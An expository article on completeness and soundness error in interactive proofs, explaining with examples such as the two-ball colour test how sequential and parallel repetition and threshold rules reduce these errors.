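# Completeness error, soundness error and error reduction by repetition in interactive proofs

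## What are completeness error and soundness error?

In computational complexity theory, an interactive proof is a procedure in which a prover tries to convince a verifier that a claim is true by answering the verifier's questions. The prover may be dishonest and, in the standard model, has unlimited computing power. The verifier follows fixed rules, tosses coins to choose its questions, and must finish in a number of steps polynomial in the length of the claim. At the end, it accepts or rejects the claim.

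Since the verdict depends partly on chance, it can be wrong in two ways. The completeness error is the largest probability, over all true claims, that the verifier rejects even though the prover follows the protocol. The soundness error is the largest probability, over all false claims and anything a dishonest prover could try, that the verifier accepts.

A written mathematical proof has neither completeness error nor soundness error, at least if the reader makes no mistakes. Goldreich (2008), in *Probabilistic Proof Systems*, compares interactive proofs to the cross-examination of a witness, which establishes facts through a process rather than a text, and only beyond reasonable doubt, not with certainty. Interactive proofs assume that the verifier distrusts the prover, since a trusting verifier could simply accept the prover's claim.

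Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985) introduced the interactive proof model in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*. László Babai independently presented a closely related model at the same conference, with King Arthur as the verifier and the wizard Merlin as the prover. According to Babai and Moran (1988), Babai wanted to extend written proofs only slightly, to cover certain problems about groups of matrices, while Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff hoped to capture the widest possible class of claims that a verifier can check efficiently.

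### The two-ball test

Suppose a prover holds two balls of the same size, weight and texture and claims they differ in colour. The verifier is colour-blind and sees no difference. They proceed as follows.

1. The verifier takes one ball in each hand and shows them to the prover.
2. The verifier puts both hands behind its back and tosses a fair coin that the prover cannot see. On heads it swaps the balls, and on tails it leaves them where they were.
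3. The verifier shows the balls again and asks whether it swapped them.
4. The verifier accepts the claim if the answer matches the coin and rejects it otherwise.

If one ball is red and the other green, an honest prover looks at them and answers correctly every time, so the completeness error is 0.

If both balls are red, the prover sees the same thing whether or not they were swapped, so its answer cannot depend on the coin, even if it has unlimited computing power. If it answers "swapped" with probability q, then the probability of heads and a correct answer is q/2, and the probability of tails and a correct answer is (1 − q)/2. These add up to 1/2 whatever q is, so the soundness error is 1/2.

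The protocol needs the verifier's coin toss. If the verifier swapped the balls every time, or in a fixed pattern, a prover could give the right answers without looking, and the soundness error would rise to 1. Arora and Barak (2007) prove the general version in *Computational Complexity*. If the verifier never tosses a coin, the prover can work out all the questions in advance and write down the whole conversation, so interaction achieves nothing beyond a written certificate.

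The verifier learns only that the prover can tell the balls apart. If both balls were red but one had a scratch, the prover could pass every time. The conclusion that the colours differ therefore depends on the example's assumption that the balls are otherwise identical, and so does the figure of 1/2.

In Oded Goldreich's version of the story, the goddess Athena identifies the jars from which a hundred glasses of nectar came. Arora and Barak use Coke and Pepsi, and Kreiker (2010), in *Complexity Theory*, gives a blind verifier a red sock and a yellow one. Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson used the same idea in a protocol for showing that two graphs are not isomorphic. A graph is a set of points with lines between some of them, and two graphs are isomorphic if renaming the points turns one into the other. The verifier secretly picks one of the two graphs, shuffles the names of its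 points, and asks the prover which graph it started from. If the graphs are not isomorphic, a sufficiently powerful prover can always tell. If they are isomorphic, a shuffled copy of one looks exactly like a shuffled copy of the other, and the prover is right half the time. The protocol matters because nobody knows how to write a short proof for every pair of non-isomorphic graphs, whereas a prover can show that two graphs are isomorphic by writing down the renaming.

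### The two definitions

Write x for a claim, V for the verifier, P for the honest prover that the protocol prescribes, and P* for any prover strategy at all. A strategy is a rule that fixes the prover's next message, given the claim and all messages so far. Then

c = the maximum, over all true claims x, of Pr[V rejects x after interacting with P]

s = the maximum, over all false claims x and all strategies P*, of Pr[V accepts x after interacting with P*]

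where c is the completeness error and s the soundness error. (Where there are infinitely many claims, the maximum stands for the least upper bound. Many authors also let c and s vary with the length of the claim.) In words:

- Completeness: there is a prover strategy P such that, for every true claim, the verifier accepts with probability at least 1 − c.
- Soundness: for every false claim and for every prover strategy P*, the verifier accepts with probability at most s.

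Because the completeness condition says "there is" a prover, while the soundness condition says "for every" prover, completeness concerns only the honest prover, which follows the protocol and has whatever abilities the protocol assumes. If some other prover fails to prove a true claim, c does not change. For example, in a recent benchmark from *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), language-model agents played the prover against a formal verifier, on claims that were all true. The protocols have a completeness error of at most one in ten billion, yet OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the stronger agents, succeeded on average in only 21 of the 40 tasks that called for several rounds of questions. The agents chose wrong methods, broke the rules on message format or ran out of time. Those failures reflect the agents'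 performance and leave the protocols' completeness error unchanged.

Soundness covers every prover strategy, not just the honest one, so the verifier doesn't need to know anything about the prover it faces. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989) wrote in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, the journal version of their paper, that the verifier need trust only the randomness of its own coin tosses. The prover may toss coins too, but it gains nothing by doing so. A randomised strategy is a mixture of deterministic ones and its success rate is their average, so at least one of them does at least as well. When bounding s, one can therefore treat the prover as deterministic and take the probability over the verifier's coins alone.

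Both bounds hold for each claim separately. The probability is over the verifier's coin tosses for a fixed claim, not over a population of claims. A checker that tosses no coins and errs only by accepting one false claim has an error rate close to zero over a population of claims. Its soundness error is still 1, because soundness error is the maximum over all false claims, and a dishonest prover can choose that one.

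For the same reason, s is not the probability that an accepted claim is false. The two-ball test has soundness error 1/2, but if a dealer brings only pairs of identical balls to it, the verifier accepts about half of them, and every claim it accepts is false.

### The gap between the errors

Neither the completeness error c nor the soundness error s means much alone. A verifier that always accepts has c = 0 and s = 1, while one that always rejects has c = 1 and s = 0. Reporting only a tiny soundness error therefore doesn't distinguish a protocol from one whose verifier always rejects.

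Between these extremes lies a whole family of useless verifiers. Let the verifier ignore the prover and accept with a fixed probability p. True claims then pass with probability p and so do false ones, which gives c = 1 − p and s = p. The two errors can thus take any pair of values that add up to 1, without any checking at all. A protocol carries information only if it does better than this, that is, if

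1 − c > s

Here 1 − c is the lowest probability that the verifier accepts a true claim from an honest prover, and s is the highest probability that it accepts a false claim from any prover. If 1 − c > s, the verifier is more likely to accept any true claim from an honest prover than any false claim from any prover. The difference 1 − c − s is the gap. In the two-ball test, the gap is 1 − 0 − 1/2 = 1/2.

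A positive gap is not enough when claims can be arbitrarily long, because if the gap shrank exponentially with the length of the claim, a polynomial-time verifier could not repeat the protocol often enough to detect it. Babai and Moran therefore require Merlin's chance of winning to stay a fixed distance away from 1/2 on every input. Dropping that restriction leads to the "games against nature" of the computer scientist Christos Papadimitriou, which define larger classes of problems. However, Goldwasser and colleagues remarked in 1985 that these games are not an efficient way to communicate a proof.

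Definitions differ in how much error they allow. Arora and Barak require the verifier to accept true claims with probability at least 2/3 and false ones with probability at most 1/3, while Goldreich's primer uses 1 and 1/2. Goldwasser and colleagues required that, for every constant k, the errors fall below 1/n^k once the claim's length n is large enough. All these choices lead to the same class of provable claims, because repeating a protocol shrinks its errors.

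The two-ball test can be weakened to match the textbook constants of 2/3 and 1/3. After the test, the verifier rolls a die and, if it shows one or two, discards the test result and rejects. True claims then pass with probability 1 × 2/3 = 2/3 and false claims with probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3.

Goldreich (2025), in *On parallel repetition of interactive proof systems*, follows a common convention by defining the error of a protocol as the larger of its two errors and assuming that it is below 1/2, which the verifier needs in order to decide by majority over many runs. Having both errors below 1/2 guarantees a gap, but a protocol can have a gap without meeting this condition. The plain two-ball test, for example, has a wide gap even though its soundness error is exactly 1/2.

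### False rejection and false acceptance

Completeness error bounds the rate at which the verifier rejects true claims, and soundness error bounds the rate at which it accepts false ones. These correspond to the two types of error in hypothesis testing. If the null hypothesis (the assumption that stands until the evidence overturns it) is "the claim is false", then accepting a false claim is a type I error and rejecting a true claim is a type II error. The soundness error s is then the significance level, and 1 − c is the power of the test, where c is the completeness error. Taking "the claim is true" as the null hypothesis would swap the type I and type II labels, which is one reason to prefer the names completeness and soundness.

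Babai and Moran describe the aim of such proofs as "efficient provability by overwhelming statistical evidence". Their first example, which has no active prover, is a randomised test that looks for a witness that a 300-digit number is composite (not prime). If the number is composite, each run finds a witness with probability above 1/2. If a thousand independent runs find no witness, Babai and Moran consider it much safer to call the number prime than to trust some very long published proofs, because this result would be so unlikely for a composite number.

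In an interactive proof, an adversarial prover chooses the answers after seeing the questions, so the definition of s takes a maximum over the prover's strategies. A statistician would usually use a single probability distribution instead, because the data in an ordinary test come from nature rather than from an opponent.

The outcome is also hard for a third party to accept because, as Babai and Moran point out, the verifier has to toss the coins itself. Someone who watches a film of the two-ball test, with fifty right answers in a row, cannot know whether the two people on the screen agreed on the swaps beforehand.

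### Private coins, public coins and the value of a game

The two-ball test is a private-coin protocol because the prover sees the verifier's questions but not the random choices behind them. In a public-coin protocol, the kind that Babai introduced, the prover sees the result of each coin toss immediately but still cannot foresee later tosses. If the coin in the two-ball test were public, the prover could read the answer from it, and the soundness error s would rise to 1.

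Shafi Goldwasser and Michael Sipser showed that keeping the verifier's random choices secret from the prover does not enlarge the class of provable claims. In Arora and Barak's version of the result, any private-coin protocol has a public-coin counterpart with at most two more rounds. The counterpart may look quite different. For graph non-isomorphism, it relies on the size of a set. Leaving aside graphs with internal symmetries, the shuffled copies of two non-isomorphic graphs form a set twice as large as the shuffled copies of two isomorphic ones. The verifier makes a random request that the prover can meet only if some member of the set fits, which is more likely when the set is larger. An honest prover will sometimes find no fit, so a single run of this test has a completeness error above zero.

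Once the claim and the verifier's rules are fixed, the protocol is a game in which the prover tries to make the verifier accept. The value of the game is the highest probability of acceptance the prover can achieve. Goldreich's 2025 note computes this value on a tree of all possible conversations. Each finished conversation, together with the verifier's coins, counts 1 if the verifier accepts and 0 if it rejects. The calculation works back from these outcomes to the root, taking the average wherever chance decides and the maximum wherever the prover decides. The result at the root is the value of the game.

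With two red balls, the prover sees the same thing whether or not the balls were swapped. Each of its two possible answers is right for one outcome of the hidden coin and wrong for the other, so each averages 1/2. The value of the tree is the maximum of these averages, which is also 1/2. With a red and a green ball, the swap visibly changes the arrangement, so the prover can pick an answer worth 1 in either case, and the value is 1.

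The soundness error is the largest value of the game over all false claims. For a true claim, the honest prover's success rate is at most the game's value, and equals it if the honest prover plays optimally.

All of this assumes a prover with unlimited computing power. An interactive argument is a protocol whose soundness holds only against provers with limited computing power, while the word "proof" is reserved for protocols that are sound against all provers. The two-ball test becomes an argument if the verifier sends the prover an encrypted record of the coin flip before asking its question. A prover that cannot break the encryption still fools the verifier about half the time, but a prover with unlimited computing power can decrypt the record and always succeed. The soundness error is therefore close to 1/2 if the maximum is taken over provers with limited computing power, and 1 if it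 is taken over all provers. Arguments give a weaker guarantee than proofs, but according to Goldreich's primer they may need less communication.

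## Why does repetition multiply the soundness error of a single prover?

The two-ball test catches a dishonest prover only half the time. To make the test more convincing, the verifier can repeat it with a new coin toss each time and accept the claim only if the prover answers correctly in every run. A prover with two red balls passes ten runs with probability (1/2)^10 = 1/1024. In the same way, repeating any single-prover interactive proof k times reduces its soundness error from s to s^k.

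This result assumes the unanimity rule, under which the verifier accepts only if every run accepts. The rule suits protocols with perfect completeness, because an honest prover of a true claim passes every run and the completeness error stays at 0. If honest provers sometimes fail, each extra run gives them another chance to fail, so the verifier needs a more lenient threshold.

The runs can take place one after another (sequential repetition) or all at once (parallel repetition). The soundness error falls to s^k in both cases, but the parallel case is harder to prove.

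### One run after another

In sequential repetition, each run starts after the previous one has ended, and the verifier tosses fresh coins for each. The prover remembers all earlier runs and can change its strategy from run to run, so it isn't obvious that the error probabilities of the runs multiply.

Suppose that the claim is false, and fix any strategy for the prover. For two runs,

Pr[both runs accept] = Pr[run 1 accepts] × Pr[run 2 accepts, given that run 1 accepted]

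The first factor is at most s, by the definition of soundness error. The second is also at most s. For any fixed history of run 1, meaning all its messages and coin tosses, the prover's behaviour in run 2 is a strategy for a single run. Another prover could have the same history written into its instructions and face the verifier only once. Since the verifier tosses fresh coins in run 2, it accepts both provers with the same probability. If that probability were above s, the second prover would contradict the definition of s.

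The probability that run 2 accepts is therefore at most s after every history, so it is also at most s on average over the histories in which run 1 accepted. The product of the two factors is at most s². With k runs, each of the k factors is at most s by the same argument, so the verifier accepts all k runs with probability at most s^k. A prover that reaches s in a single run can reach exactly s^k by repeating its strategy.

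The proof works only if the verifier tosses new coins for each run. If the verifier tossed one coin and used it for all ten runs of the two-ball test, a prover that always said "swapped" would pass all ten whenever the coin showed heads, so the soundness error would stay at 1/2.

The proof does not need the runs to be independent. It only requires that the prover's probability of passing the next run is at most s, whatever happened in earlier runs. Suppose a prover with two red balls answers the first question and, if its answer was wrong, refuses to answer the second. Run 2 then accepts with probability 1/4 overall, but with probability 1/2 if run 1 accepted. The runs are therefore dependent, but the prover still passes both with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, as the bound allows.

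The argument also doesn't depend on how much computation it takes to find or use the best history, because the prover has unlimited computing power. In *Sequential Iteration of Interactive Arguments and an Efficient Zero-Knowledge Argument for NP*, Damgård (1997) calls the exponential decrease in soundness error trivial for interactive proofs but finds it more complex when provers have limited computing power.

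### How many runs the verifier needs

With s = 1/2, the error after 10 runs is 1 in 1,024. After 20 runs it is about 1 in a million, and after 40 runs about 1 in a trillion. A weaker protocol takes longer. To bring the soundness error down to a target e, the verifier needs the smallest whole number k for which s^k ≤ e, which means

k ≥ ln(1/e) / ln(1/s)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The table gives the number of runs for four protocols and three targets.

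| Soundness error of one run | One in a thousand | One in a million | One in a trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 7 | 13 | 26 |
| 1/2 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| 0.9 | 66 | 132 | 263 |
| 0.99 | 688 | 1,375 | 2,750 |

Squaring the target error e, for example from one in a million to one in a trillion, only doubles the number of runs needed. The number is much more sensitive to how often a single run catches a dishonest prover. If a run rejects every false claim with probability at least d, so that s = 1 − d, then ln(1/e)/d runs (rounded up) are enough, and for small d the verifier needs nearly that many. Reaching an error of one in a million takes 132 runs at d = 0.1 and about ten times as many at d = 0.01.

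A polynomial-time verifier can therefore complete the required runs if d falls like 1/n for claims of length n, since the number of runs then grows only in proportion to n. It cannot do so if d shrinks exponentially, because the number of runs then grows exponentially.

A verifier that repeats the proof sequentially can stop at the first failure. If the claim is false, it begins run 2 with probability at most s, run 3 with probability at most s², and so on, so the expected number of runs is less than 1 + s + s² + ... = 1/(1 − s). This bound is 2 for the two-ball test, even if the verifier has planned forty runs, and 10 for a test with s = 0.9 and 132 planned runs.

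Running a protocol k times in sequence takes k times as many rounds of messages as running it once. If each run consisted of one question and one answer, exchanged by post in a day, forty runs would take forty days.

### Asking all the questions at once

To save time, the verifier can run k copies of the protocol side by side, which is called parallel repetition. It sends the first messages of all copies together, waits for all the answers, then sends all the second messages, and so on. As Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız explain in *On Parallel Repetition of PCPs*, this leaves the number of rounds unchanged but multiplies the amount of communication in each direction and the number of coin tosses by k.

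The verifier tosses separate coins for each copy and runs each one independently of the others. The prover, however, sees the questions of all copies before it answers any of them, so it can let its answer in one copy depend on the question in another.

The proof for the sequential case therefore fails here. Consider a public-coin protocol in which the verifier tosses a coin and asks for one thing on heads and another on tails. Suppose that, for some false claim, the prover can supply what the verifier asks for on heads, but no prover could do so on tails. The verifier then accepts this claim in a single run with probability at most 1/2.

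Now let the verifier run two copies in parallel. The prover sees both coins and decides to give a deliberately wrong answer in copy 1 whenever the coin in copy 2 shows tails. Copy 1 then accepts only if both coins show heads. As a result, whenever copy 1 accepts, copy 2 accepts too:

Pr[copy 2 accepts, given that copy 1 accepted] = 1

In sequential repetition this probability could not exceed 1/2, because the verifier tosses the second coin after the first run is over. In parallel repetition, the prover can tie the result of copy 1 to a coin in copy 2, so the coins of copy 2 are no longer fair once we know that copy 1 accepted.

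In this example the prover gains nothing overall. Copy 1 accepts with probability 1/4 instead of 1/2, so both copies accept with probability 1/4 × 1 = 1/4. But one example doesn't rule out a strategy that links the copies more cleverly and beats s². Goldreich warns in his 2025 note against simply assuming that the best strategy is to play each copy separately. The assumption needs a proof because, although it is correct for a single prover with unlimited computing power, it is wrong for several provers and for provers with limited computing power.

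### The game tree of one copy

Goldreich's proof uses the tree of all possible conversations, which also gives the value of a game. He fixes a claim and the verifier's rules, and assumes that the verifier sends the first message and the prover sends the last, since an empty message can be added if necessary. At the start, the verifier draws all the coin tosses it will need. Goldreich calls this string the random pad.

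Each node of the tree stands for a history, the list of messages sent up to some point. The root is the empty history. The levels alternate between verifier nodes, where the verifier sends the next message, and prover nodes, where the prover does. After the prover's last message, we add an imaginary message in which the verifier reveals the pad. This is necessary because a verifier with private coins may base its verdict on coin tosses that do not appear in the conversation. Each leaf therefore consists of a complete conversation and a pad, which together determine the verdict.

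As before, a leaf has value 1 or 0, a verifier node takes the average of its children (the nodes one message further on), and a prover node takes their maximum. The average is weighted by the probability of each possible verifier message. All pads consistent with the verifier's messages so far are equally likely, so the probability of a next message is the fraction of those pads that produce it. In the two-ball test with a red and a green ball, half the pads lead to a visible swap and half do not, so each of the two messages has weight 1/2.

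A prover can achieve the root's value by always moving to a child with the largest value. It knows which node it is at because it has seen all the messages so far. No prover can do better, because at each prover node it must choose a child, and no child has a value above the maximum.

### The tree of k copies

When k copies run in parallel, a history consists of k separate histories of the same length, one for each copy. Each node of the new tree therefore corresponds to a list of k nodes of the old one. Write (v1, ..., vk) for such a node and val for the value of a node in either tree. Goldreich proves that

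val(v1, ..., vk) = val(v1) × ... × val(vk)

for every node of the new tree. He starts at the leaves and works back to the root by induction: at each step he assumes that the formula holds for all children of a node and shows that it also holds for the node itself.

At a leaf, every copy has ended with a value of 0 or 1. The product of these values is 1 if every copy accepts and 0 otherwise, which matches the unanimity rule.

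**Verifier nodes.** Take two copies first. Suppose that in copy 1 the verifier's next message is a with probability p(a) and leads to a node of value u(a), and that in copy 2 it is b with probability q(b) and leads to a node of value w(b). By the induction assumption, the pair of messages (a, b) leads to a node of value u(a) × w(b). Since the verifier uses separate coins in the two copies, this pair has probability p(a) × q(b). The value of the node is therefore

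sum over all a and b of p(a) q(b) u(a) w(b) = [sum over a of p(a) u(a)] × [sum over b of q(b) w(b)]

The two brackets on the right are val(v1) and val(v2). The same factoring works for k copies.

For example, suppose that the next message in copy 1 leads to a value of 0.2 or 0.8, and in copy 2 to a value of 0 or 1, with equal probabilities. Both averages are 0.5. The products for the four combinations are 0, 0.2, 0 and 0.8, and their average is 0.25, which is 0.5 × 0.5. If the verifier used the same coin for both copies, so that 0.8 always came with 1 and 0.2 always came with 0, the average would be (0.8 + 0)/2 = 0.4, and this step of the proof would fail.

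The coins also stay independent as the conversation goes on, as the argument requires. Suppose the messages so far leave 4 possible pads in copy 1 and 8 in copy 2. The verifier's messages in each copy depend only on that copy's pad and conversation, so any of the 4 pads can occur with any of the 8, and all 32 pairs are equally likely. This holds even if the prover's answers in one copy depended on questions in the other, because those answers are already part of the history. In the example with the deliberate wrong answers, the coins became linked only because we conditioned on copy 1 accepting. In the tree, we avoid this problem by conditioning only on the messages exchanged so far, not on whether a copy accepts.

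At a prover node, the prover chooses one message for each copy, in any combination. By the induction assumption, each combination leads to a node whose value is a product of k numbers, one per copy, and each number depends only on the message in that copy. None of these numbers is negative, so the prover maximizes the product by maximizing each factor, and the value of the node is again val(v1) × ... × val(vk). For example, if its choices in copy 1 have values 0.3 and 0.6, and those in copy 2 have values 0.5 and 0.9, the best combination has value 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. The prover can make its message in copy 1 depend on what happens in copy 2, but this doesn't help, because the best message in copy 1 is the same whatever happens in copy 2.

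This completes the induction. At the root, every factor is the value p of a single copy, so the value of the k-fold game is p^k. Taking the maximum over all false claims gives a soundness error of exactly s^k.

The step for prover nodes requires a single prover that sees the whole history. If there were two provers that could not communicate, each would see only its own part of the history and would have to give the same answer at all nodes that looked the same to it. Neither could choose the best message for each node, and with several provers the product formula can fail. The step also requires that the prover can find the best message, however many nodes it has to search. Goldreich describes the tree as a thought experiment that nobody needs to carry out efficiently, which is fine for a computationally unlimited prover but not for a limited one.

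### Two copies of the two-ball test

Suppose the prover claims that each of two pairs contains balls of different colours, but all four balls are red. For each pair, the verifier tosses a hidden coin and swaps the balls if it lands heads. The prover sees four red balls however the coins land, so there is only one prover node. The prover has four possible answers there, and for each answer the four outcomes of the coins are equally likely.

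| Answers for pair 1 and pair 2 | Heads, heads | Heads, tails | Tails, heads | Tails, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped, swapped | Accept | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| Swapped, not swapped | Reject | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| Not swapped, swapped | Reject | Reject | Accept | Reject |
| Not swapped, not swapped | Reject | Reject | Reject | Accept |

Every row contains one acceptance in four outcomes, so each answer has an average value of 1/4. The maximum over the four answers is therefore also 1/4, which equals 1/2 × 1/2. The prover can give the same answer for both pairs, or opposite answers, but this only changes which outcome it wins on.

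In the public-coin example with the deliberate wrong answers, the prover sees the coins before it answers, so the calculation takes place in a different part of the tree. If both coins show heads, the prover can satisfy the verifier in both copies, and the prover node has value 1. For the other three outcomes the value is 0, because the prover cannot satisfy the verifier in at least one copy. The verifier node above them averages 1, 0, 0 and 0, which again gives 1/4. The deliberate wrong answers only affect copies that the prover plays after it has already lost.

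### Different claims in different copies

The proof never uses the fact that all copies concern the same claim. Goldreich therefore extends the result to a prover that makes k claims at once, one in each copy. Each claim has its own tree, and a node of the combined tree is a list of nodes from these k trees. The three steps of the induction stay the same. If p(x) is the highest probability with which a prover can get claim x accepted in a single copy, the highest probability of getting all k claims accepted is

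p(x1) × p(x2) × ... × p(xk)

Suppose the first pair in the two-ball example is red and red, and the second is red and green. The prover can see whether the verifier swapped the second pair, so it always answers correctly for that pair, but it has to guess for the first. It passes both copies with probability 1/2 × 1 = 1/2.

True claims thus make it neither easier nor harder for a prover to get a false one accepted. If a prover makes 100 claims, 3 of them false, and the verifier runs one copy for each claim with s = 1/2, it accepts the whole batch with probability at most 1/8. If only one claim is false, the bound is 1/2, as it would be for that claim alone. The verifier can reduce this bound to 1/1024 by running ten copies for every claim, and it can run all 1,000 copies in parallel.

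The bound applies to accepting the batch as a whole. If the verifier judges each claim separately, each false claim can still be accepted with probability up to s. With 3 false claims and s = 1/2, a prover that plays the copies independently can get at least one false claim accepted with probability 1 − (1/2)³ = 7/8.

### When the copies do not keep in step

Sequential and parallel repetition are two ways of scheduling the same k copies. A prover might have even more freedom. For example, it might answer the first question of copy 3, wait for its second question, and then turn to copy 1. In *An Efficient Parallel Repetition Theorem*, Håstad, Pass and colleagues consider such concurrent provers, which have limited computing power but can schedule their conversations with the k verifiers as they like.

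With a small change, the game-tree argument also covers an unlimited prover that chooses which copy moves next, so the k histories can have different lengths. If it is the prover's turn in the chosen copy, its best move is to a child with the same value as the current node, because the value of a prover node is the maximum of its children's values. If it is the verifier's turn, the children's values average to the value of the current node. The values of the other k − 1 copies don't change. Whichever copy the prover chooses, its best chance of passing all k copies is still the product of the k values, so it gains nothing by choosing the order.

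This argument covers both sequential repetition, where the prover finishes copy 1 before starting copy 2, and parallel repetition, where the prover collects all the questions before answering any.

### Turning a k-copy prover into a one-copy prover

The sequential proof turned a prover that did too well in a series of runs into one that did too well in a single run. A similar argument works for parallel repetition. *A Parallel Repetition Theorem for Constant-Round Arthur-Merlin Games* (Pass and Venkitasubramaniam, 2012) gives one for public-coin protocols. It starts with provers that have unlimited computing power, as a warm-up for the harder case of provers with limited computing power.

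Suppose a prover B passes all k parallel copies with probability e. Pass and Venkitasubramaniam build a new prover that interacts with the real verifier in just one copy and uses B as follows.

1. It picks one of the k copies at random, say copy i, to be the real one.
2. It passes the real verifier's messages to B as the messages of copy i, and sends B's answers in copy i back to the real verifier.
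3. In the other k − 1 copies, it plays the verifier itself. Instead of tossing coins for these copies, it searches through all possible messages and picks those that give it the best chance of passing the real copy.

With public coins, the verifier's next message can be any string of coin tosses, whatever has happened before. The new prover can therefore make up the verifier's messages in the other copies without knowing any hidden coins.

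Let w(i) be the probability that the new prover succeeds when copy i is the real one. Pass and Venkitasubramaniam show that w(1) × ... × w(k) is at least e. This holds at the end of the conversation because if B has passed all the copies, it has passed each of them. In any earlier round, the verifier's messages in different copies are independent, so the product of the k averages equals the average of the products over all combinations of messages. For any one combination, the new prover does at least as well with the messages it picked as it would with the messages in that combination. The inequality therefore carries over from each round to the one before it.

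Since the new prover picks i at random, its overall success probability is the average of w(1), ..., w(k). An average of positive numbers is never smaller than their geometric mean, which is the k-th root of their product. The new prover therefore passes a single copy with probability at least e^(1/k). Since e^(1/k) cannot exceed s, e is at most s^k. For example, if s = 1/2, no B can pass two copies with probability 0.36, because the new prover would then pass one copy with probability at least 0.6.

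Suppose B is the prover that spoiled its answer in copy 1 when the other coin showed tails. It passes both copies with probability 1/4. If copy 1 is the real one, the new prover sets the imaginary coin of copy 2 to heads, so B does not spoil its answer, and the new prover passes if the real coin shows heads. If copy 2 is the real one, the new prover also passes if the real coin shows heads. Its success rate is 1/2 in both cases, the square root of 1/4.

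### From boards to folklore

Babai and Moran used parallel repetition in their 1988 paper on public-coin games. Arthur and Merlin play the same game on several boards at once, and Merlin wins overall if he wins on more than half of them. Babai and Moran bounded the error by treating the boards as independent trials, assuming that Merlin's moves are always optimal and uniquely determined. This leaves out the case that makes parallel repetition hard to analyze, in which Merlin's moves on one board depend on another. If Merlin must win on every board, one can show from the game tree that this dependence does not help him, but the majority rule needs a further argument.

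For years, researchers relied on the result for general interactive proofs without a published proof. In the second edition (2000) of his 1998 book *Modern Cryptography, Probabilistic Proofs and Pseudorandomness*, Goldreich calls it "a folklore for which no proof has ever appeared" and proves it in an appendix. In a 2025 note, he reproduces that proof with small changes and still labels the lemma as folklore. He calls the proof straightforward but tedious. Pass and Venkitasubramaniam credit the result to Babai and Moran and to Goldreich's book.

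### Rounds against simultaneous messages

Sequential and parallel repetition give the same soundness error, with the same number of coin tosses and roughly the same amount of communication. For a protocol with one question and one answer, forty sequential runs take eighty messages, while forty parallel copies take two long ones. However, in parallel repetition the verifier can't stop after the first failure, since it has already asked all the questions, and an honest prover has to prepare forty answers even if fewer would have satisfied the verifier.

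The number of rounds matters in theory as well as in practice, since Babai and Moran classify public-coin games by the number of moves. They prove that, for t ≥ 2, any game with 2t moves has an equivalent game with only t moves. Their proof first makes the error of the original game very small by playing copies of it in parallel, which makes the messages longer but adds no moves. Repeating the game sequentially would add more moves than the theorem removes.

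Babai and Moran describe another advantage of two-move games, which is that proofs can be passed on to later generations. If everyone agreed on a certified random string, such as the output of a Geiger counter, it could replace Arthur's opening move, and Merlin's reply could be recorded for anyone to check later. This no longer works if Arthur has to move again after Merlin and Merlin has to reply again, as happens when a two-move game is repeated sequentially. Repeating the game in parallel keeps it to two moves, so one long random string and one long reply are enough.

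Parallel repetition does not always preserve zero knowledge, the property that the verifier learns nothing except that the claim is true. Pass and Venkitasubramaniam note this, citing a result by Oded Goldreich and Hugo Krawczyk.

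## How are both errors reduced when honest provers sometimes fail?

Suppose that the two balls really do differ in colour, but that the light is poor and the honest prover misjudges a swap one time in twenty. The completeness error c is then 0.05. Under the unanimity rule, an honest prover passes all k runs with probability (1 − c)^k, so the completeness error of the repeated test is

1 − (1 − c)^k

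With c = 0.05, this is 40% after ten runs, 64% after twenty and 99.4% after a hundred. Twenty runs reduce the soundness error to about one in a million, but the verifier then rejects almost two out of three true claims. With the textbook value of 1/3 for both errors, thirteen runs are enough to bring the soundness error below one in a million, but an honest prover passes all thirteen with probability (2/3)^13, or about 0.5%.

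### Counting acceptances

The verifier can reduce both errors by tolerating a few failures. Under a threshold rule, it runs k copies and accepts the claim if at least t of them accept. Two special cases are the majority rule, under which more than half the copies must accept, and unanimity, under which all must (t = k). The table shows the results for twenty copies of the two-ball test when an honest prover errs 5% of the time and a dishonest prover, whose balls are identical, can only guess.

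| Right answers required out of 20 | True claim rejected | False claim accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 64% | 0.0001% |
| 19 | 26% | 0.002% |
| 18 | 7.5% | 0.02% |
| 17 | 1.6% | 0.13% |
| 16 | 0.26% | 0.59% |
| 15 | 0.03% | 2.1% |

For a fixed number of copies, moving the threshold lowers one error but raises the other. To shrink both, the verifier needs more copies and a threshold t that stays at a fixed fraction θ = t/k of them. As k grows, the share of right answers settles near 0.95 for the honest prover and near 0.5 for the guesser, so any θ strictly between these values separates the two provers once k is large enough. In general, θ must lie between s and 1 − c, which is possible whenever the protocol has a gap.

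A simple majority is not enough for the two-ball test, because in any odd number of runs a guesser gets most answers right with probability 1/2. If either error is 1/2 or more, the verifier has to use a threshold other than half the runs.

### The bound for honest provers

An honest prover plays each copy separately, and the verifier tosses separate coins for each, so the verdicts in the k copies are independent. The Chernoff bound, a standard estimate of how far the average of many independent trials strays from its expected value, then gives

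Pr[fewer than θk copies accept] ≤ exp(−2(1 − c − θ)²k)

for a true claim, where exp(x) means e^x. With c = 1/3 and a majority rule, the difference 1 − c − θ is 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6, so the completeness error is at most exp(−k/18). It falls exponentially with the number of copies, whereas under unanimity it rose towards 1.

### Why a dishonest prover is harder to bound

If the copies run one after another, the same estimate bounds the soundness error. The prover's chance of passing the next run is at most s whatever happened in earlier runs, so it is no more likely to reach any given number of acceptances than it would be in independent trials with success probability s.

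In parallel repetition the prover sees all the questions before answering, so it can make the verdicts depend on each other. Each copy taken alone still accepts with probability at most s, so the expected number of acceptances in k copies is at most sk. But the prover needs only a majority, and it gains nothing from extra acceptances or from falling just short. It might therefore arrange the verdicts to reach a majority more often than it could if they were independent.

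Suppose the verifier runs three copies with s = 1/3 and requires at least two to accept. A prover that plays the copies independently succeeds with probability 7/27, or about 26%. A prover that could make exactly two copies, chosen at random, accept half of the time, and none accept otherwise, would succeed with probability 1/2. Each copy would still accept with probability only 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, as the soundness error allows. With many copies, this kind of correlation could produce a majority with probability close to 2/3, so adding copies would not help the verifier.

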